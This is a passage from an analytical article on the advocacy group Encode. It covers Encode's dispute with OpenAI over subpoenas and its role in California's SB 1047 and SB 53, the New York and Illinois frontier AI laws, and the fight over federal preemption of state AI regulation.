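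Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied the same day. He said it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in hurting the company. He described the subpoena as routine, saying that lawyers ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that deputies often work part-time serving legal papers. OpenAI's law firm had told him that someone phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

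OpenAI attorney Ann O'Leary had already made the accusation about money more bluntly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, she said the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them" and that OpenAI wanted to know whether their backers owned stakes in its competitors. Revanur replied that Encode respected OpenAI and wanted its mission to succeed, and that any suggestion of another motive was "false and a distraction." Calvin said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to anyone there.

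OpenAI has produced no public evidence of a link between Musk and Encode. O'Leary's wider question is fair to ask of any group that lobbies for laws affecting an industry, and Encode has only partly answered it by publishing a list of funders without amounts. In its subpoena, OpenAI also asked about coordination with the Future of Life Institute. That connection was already public, since the two groups had written to Congress together in 2023.

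The request about SB 53 is much harder to defend. If OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind the bill, it could have asked for documents that mentioned him. Kwon is right that lawyers often start with broad requests and then negotiate, but negotiating is itself a burden for a group with three employees. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such tactics might be appropriate in a fight between giant companies but were "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. In August, a judge in the Musk case had also expressed unease about how much material OpenAI was seeking, though the remark was about the company's discovery efforts in general.

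This doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. Its lawyers may have sincerely suspected Musk and drafted the requests carelessly. But OpenAI reportedly also asked another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, for all its documents and communications about SB 1047 or a bill that might have blocked the restructuring, so its interest in legislation went beyond one badly worded request.

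Some of the criticism came from OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, who wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised some of the company's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work."

Calvin and Kwon also disagreed about whether OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Kwon said it hadn't and had only commented on how to make the bill consistent with other standards. The company had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI. Kwon said OpenAI was among the first to sign the European code. The change OpenAI requested could have excused it from much of the bill. Contrary to Kwon's denial, Field reported that OpenAI had publicly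 fought the legislation, and Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the company kept lobbying against SB 53 after dropping its formal opposition.

### Relations after the dispute

Encode later took a much softer tone in a statement on X, which said OpenAI had reasonably been concerned about collusion, wanted to be "a force for good" and was "criticized disproportionately." Qureshi, who read out parts of the statement in the 80,000 Hours interview, thought the group sounded intimidated. Revanur answered that the statement had also said OpenAI fell well below the standards it should hold itself to. She had wanted the public to know about the subpoenas, but she also expected to meet OpenAI's lobbyists in every state where Encode backed a bill and wanted to be able to work with them.

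That is a sensible reason for a lobbying group to be polite, but Qureshi's explanation may also be true. An organization that has just learned how expensive a fight with OpenAI can be has another reason to end it.

By 2026, Revanur said, Encode's relationship with OpenAI had "improved quite a bit." Her best evidence was that OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill requiring third-party audits, a requirement Qureshi said the company had opposed during the debate over SB 53. Revanur did not claim the credit. She thought OpenAI's own researchers had begun to notice its lobbying and complain about it, and that outside pressure had helped. She also thought the company was learning that fighting every AI regulation was a bad strategy when the public was growing more upset about AI.

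Encode has continued to criticize OpenAI even as relations between them have improved. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without certain safeguards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said its safety plan didn't require them because the model had shown no sign of being able to act on its own over long periods. Calvin publicly disputed this, writing that the company should have admitted it hadn't followed its plan.

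## What has the new focus achieved?

Encode has helped pass frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and helped stop Congress from overriding them. The evidence for its role is strongest in California, where it co-sponsored SB 53, a much weaker law than the one it first asked for. It has no comparable recent wins on the issues it started with.

### SB 1047

In California, an outside organization can co-sponsor a bill, which means it helps with the text and takes part in negotiations. A legislator still introduces the bill and has the final say on its contents. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that advocacy groups in other states don't usually get such an inside role. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, authored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Revanur said he made many of the decisions.

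Encode Justice co-sponsored SB 1047 with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Revanur testified on April 2 and June 18, 2024, and Gandhi testified on April 23 and July 2, according to CalMatters' *Sneha Revanur* and *Sunny Gandhi*.

The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable "critical harm." This included mass casualties from a weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have limited what companies could do, as well as making them disclose more.

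SB 1047 passed the legislature in late August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe to act, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing. He then convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley.

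Although Li had opposed SB 1047, the group's recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had vetoed, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The main omission was legal liability, which the experts barely discussed.

### SB 53

Encode co-sponsored SB 53 with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The bill originally covered whistleblowers and public computing. On July 9, 2025, three weeks after the experts published their final report, Wiener expanded it to require safety plans and incident reports. An Assembly committee then added yearly third-party audits, which would start in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

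The audits lasted less than two months. By early September, legislators had made a series of changes to satisfy opponents, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed. Among other things, they:

- removed the audits
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue threshold for the strictest rules from $100 million to $500 million a year
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections
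- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually caused harm
- let companies report the risks of internal deployment to the state confidentially instead of publishing them

A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. At least one change, however, broadened the definition of catastrophic risk. The threshold fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, while the alternative threshold of more than $1 billion in damage stayed the same.

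Newsom signed SB 53 that month, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The table compares SB 53 with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The information on SB 1047's penalties comes from the law firm Pillsbury.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
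| Safety plans | Required before training, with a duty to take reasonable care against critical harm | Large developers must publish a plan and follow it, but choose their own standards |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Third-party audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general | To the state's emergency office within 15 days; to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
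| Whistleblowers | Employees could report violations or unreasonable risks to the state | Protects only employees whose job involves the risk of safety incidents |
| Internal deployment | No use, beyond training and evaluation, that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Safety plans must cover it; the state gets confidential risk summaries, normally every three months |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30 percent for later violations | Up to $1 million |

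Under SB 1047, a company that spent $100 million on computing power to train a model could have owed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

Under SB 53, each company decides how much risk is acceptable and has to explain its decision. Transformer pointed out that most of the companies the law covers were already publishing safety policies, though inconsistently. Revanur largely agrees, and told 80,000 Hours that the "real win" was giving well-resourced states the capacity to regulate AI quickly if the federal government doesn't. That depends on states hiring people who understand the technology, which she said Encode is now working on in California and New York.

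One practical difference SB 53 has already made is that a company that ignores its own safety plan may now be breaking the law, not just a promise. That is why the February 2026 complaint about OpenAI's coding model was a legal accusation as well as an embarrassment.

### How much credit does Encode deserve for SB 53?

Qureshi suggested to Revanur that SB 53 might have been an easy win because it was weaker than SB 1047 and politicians had become more worried about AI after the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Revanur said these were "all fair critiques" and acknowledged that politicians in Sacramento were already anxious about the new models and that her side had to bargain away the audits.

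A forecast from September 2025 supports Qureshi's point. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer that he was about 75 percent confident SB 53 would become law by the end of the month. Its supporters didn't need a miracle, since even a critic of the earlier bill thought this one would probably pass.

Revanur argues that much of the work for SB 53 was done during the SB 1047 campaign, which built a coalition, got legislators used to the idea of regulating frontier AI and pushed Newsom into appointing his experts. The last claim is well supported. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release on the passage of SB 53, that Newsom convened the group after the veto and that the bill drew on its recommendations. Encode and Economic Security California Action were the only groups to co-sponsor both bills, so they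 have the best claim to credit for any help SB 1047 gave SB 53.

But Revanur also said that the word "liability" alone had stirred up opposition to SB 1047, and that the bill may have been too aggressive too soon. If so, a milder bill might have become law in 2024, and SB 1047 may have been a tactical mistake even if it helped its successor.

Her most specific claim is that industry lobbyists wanted to take internal deployment out of SB 53, and that it stayed in mainly because Encode negotiated hard. Covering internal deployment matters because a company's most capable model may be one that the public can't use.

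The bill's history fits her account. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as requiring companies to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. By September, the bill required them only to send the state confidential summaries. The provision survived in a weaker form, as one would expect if one side had tried to remove it and the other had defended it. Transformer also reported that companies were complaining about the bill mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public.

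This doesn't show who did the defending. Wiener's office named Encode as a sponsor but didn't say what any sponsor contributed. The other co-sponsors praised the bill in a July press release from Encode AI (2025) without discussing the negotiations. Seve Christian, Wiener's lead staffer on SB 53, later went to work for Encode, which suggests the two offices got on well. It also means one of the people best placed to confirm the story is no longer independent of Encode.

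Encode probably deserves about as much credit for SB 53 as the other two co-sponsors, and less than Wiener, who wrote both bills and kept pursuing legislation after the veto. The claim about internal deployment is plausible, but the only evidence for it is Revanur's own account.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored, became law in December 2025 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature originally passed it with an audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. The final version is close to SB 53, but companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million.

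Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It has the same reporting deadline and maximum fines as the New York law and is the first in the country to require third-party audits of large frontier AI developers. Every year from 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor can see unredacted safety documents and checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer pays for the audit but can't make payment depend on the result. It must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

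Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, pointed out that a company could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The auditor checks whether the company followed its own plan, which may not be good enough. Wisor still called the law a "huge step forward."

Another criticism of SB 53 is that a weak California law would set a low standard for everyone else. In response, Revanur told 80,000 Hours that states feel more comfortable acting once another state has gone first, and that the standard can keep rising. It did rise in Illinois, but New York passed its law after California and also ended up without audits.

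Encode says it "helped pass" both laws, but its part in them is harder to check. Dougherty named Wisor as one of the advocates who helped shape the Illinois bill and didn't mention Encode. According to Encode, its representatives stood near Pritzker at the signing, which suggests that they had helped but doesn't show how.

The biggest AI companies also had reasons to want these laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which passed the Illinois House unanimously and the Senate by 52 votes to 5. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that lawmakers were pursuing a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. A company that already has to comply in California loses little if other states copy the same rules, and it avoids having to follow fifty different sets. The companies' interest may explain the spread of SB 53's model at least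 as well as Encode's lobbying does. It explains the audits less easily, because TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, objected that Illinois was asking private auditors to make subjective judgments without national standards.

### The fight over federal preemption

All three state laws would matter much less if the federal government overrode them. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate dropped the proposal that summer. Encode AI said it had led five open letters against the proposal in six weeks, with support from more than 150 organizations and 850 parents.

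Encode claims on its website that it built and still runs the coalition that defeated the moratorium. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Revanur said more modestly that Encode had contributed alongside groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation. Her colleague Adam Billen runs monthly calls for hundreds of allies, including religious and social conservatives, Nashville singers and Hollywood actors worried about voice cloning, and mothers whose children died after using AI companions. Revanur thinks many of them would not have found each other otherwise.

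That is believable, and organizing calls and letters is real work. But many of these groups had their own strong reasons to oppose the moratorium. Revanur also admitted that it is easier to unite people against something than to get them to support the same bill, so her modest version is safer to believe.

Supporters of preemption have kept trying. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main moves by the Trump administration:

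- In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard."
- In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement arguing that federal rules already override parts of some state AI laws.

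None of these is a statute, and by the end of November 2026 Congress had still not passed one overriding the state laws. The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The two had circulated a draft in June that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws Encode worked on.

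The politics then moved in Encode's favor. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption," under which a federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones alone, so Illinois's audits could survive. This is close to what Revanur wants, since she said that opponents of preemption would negotiate only for something stronger than the state laws. But Trahan's plan isn't law, and someone would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

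### Nuclear weapons and deepfakes

Encode also claims credit for a provision in the fiscal year 2025 defense bill. The provision made it official U.S. policy that AI must not compromise nuclear safeguards and that a launch must always require positive action by the president. Encode calls this "our provision" and the first U.S. law on AI in nuclear launches. The principle is worth having in law, but the public evidence for Encode's part in it comes mostly from Encode itself.

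The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in 2025, made it a federal crime to publish deepfake pornography of people without their consent. Encode had been campaigning on deepfakes since at least 2024. Of its recent wins, this one will probably matter most to people AI has already harmed.

### What became of the original agenda?

Encode's lack of recent wins on criminal justice, facial recognition or algorithmic discrimination reflects a shift that began before it changed its name. CalMatters has two entries for Revanur's testimony in the California legislature's 2023–2024 session, both on SB 1047. Gandhi's listed testimony was also all on SB 1047. Encode Justice's chapters were still working on surveillance in 2024, but the national leaders' work in Sacramento was on frontier AI.

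Other organizations have carried on the older work, with mixed results. In 2024, Colorado passed the kind of law Encode Justice had sought since its early days, protecting people from discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI and the U.S. Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which also tracks pretrial risk scores, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements," according to Broadband Breakfast. Encode doesn't list any role in the dispute.

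Encode's campaign against preemption is its best claim to still be serving its original cause. A ten-year ban on state AI regulation could have blocked new state laws on biased hiring tools or police facial recognition, as well as laws on frontier AI. By helping to defeat the ban, Encode protected other groups' ability to pass laws on hiring tools and facial recognition, even though it no longer worked on those issues itself.

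SB 315, one of Encode's new victories, preempts local AI regulation in Illinois, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If courts read that provision broadly, it could stop an Illinois city from passing the kind of facial recognition limits that Encode Justice supported in Minneapolis.
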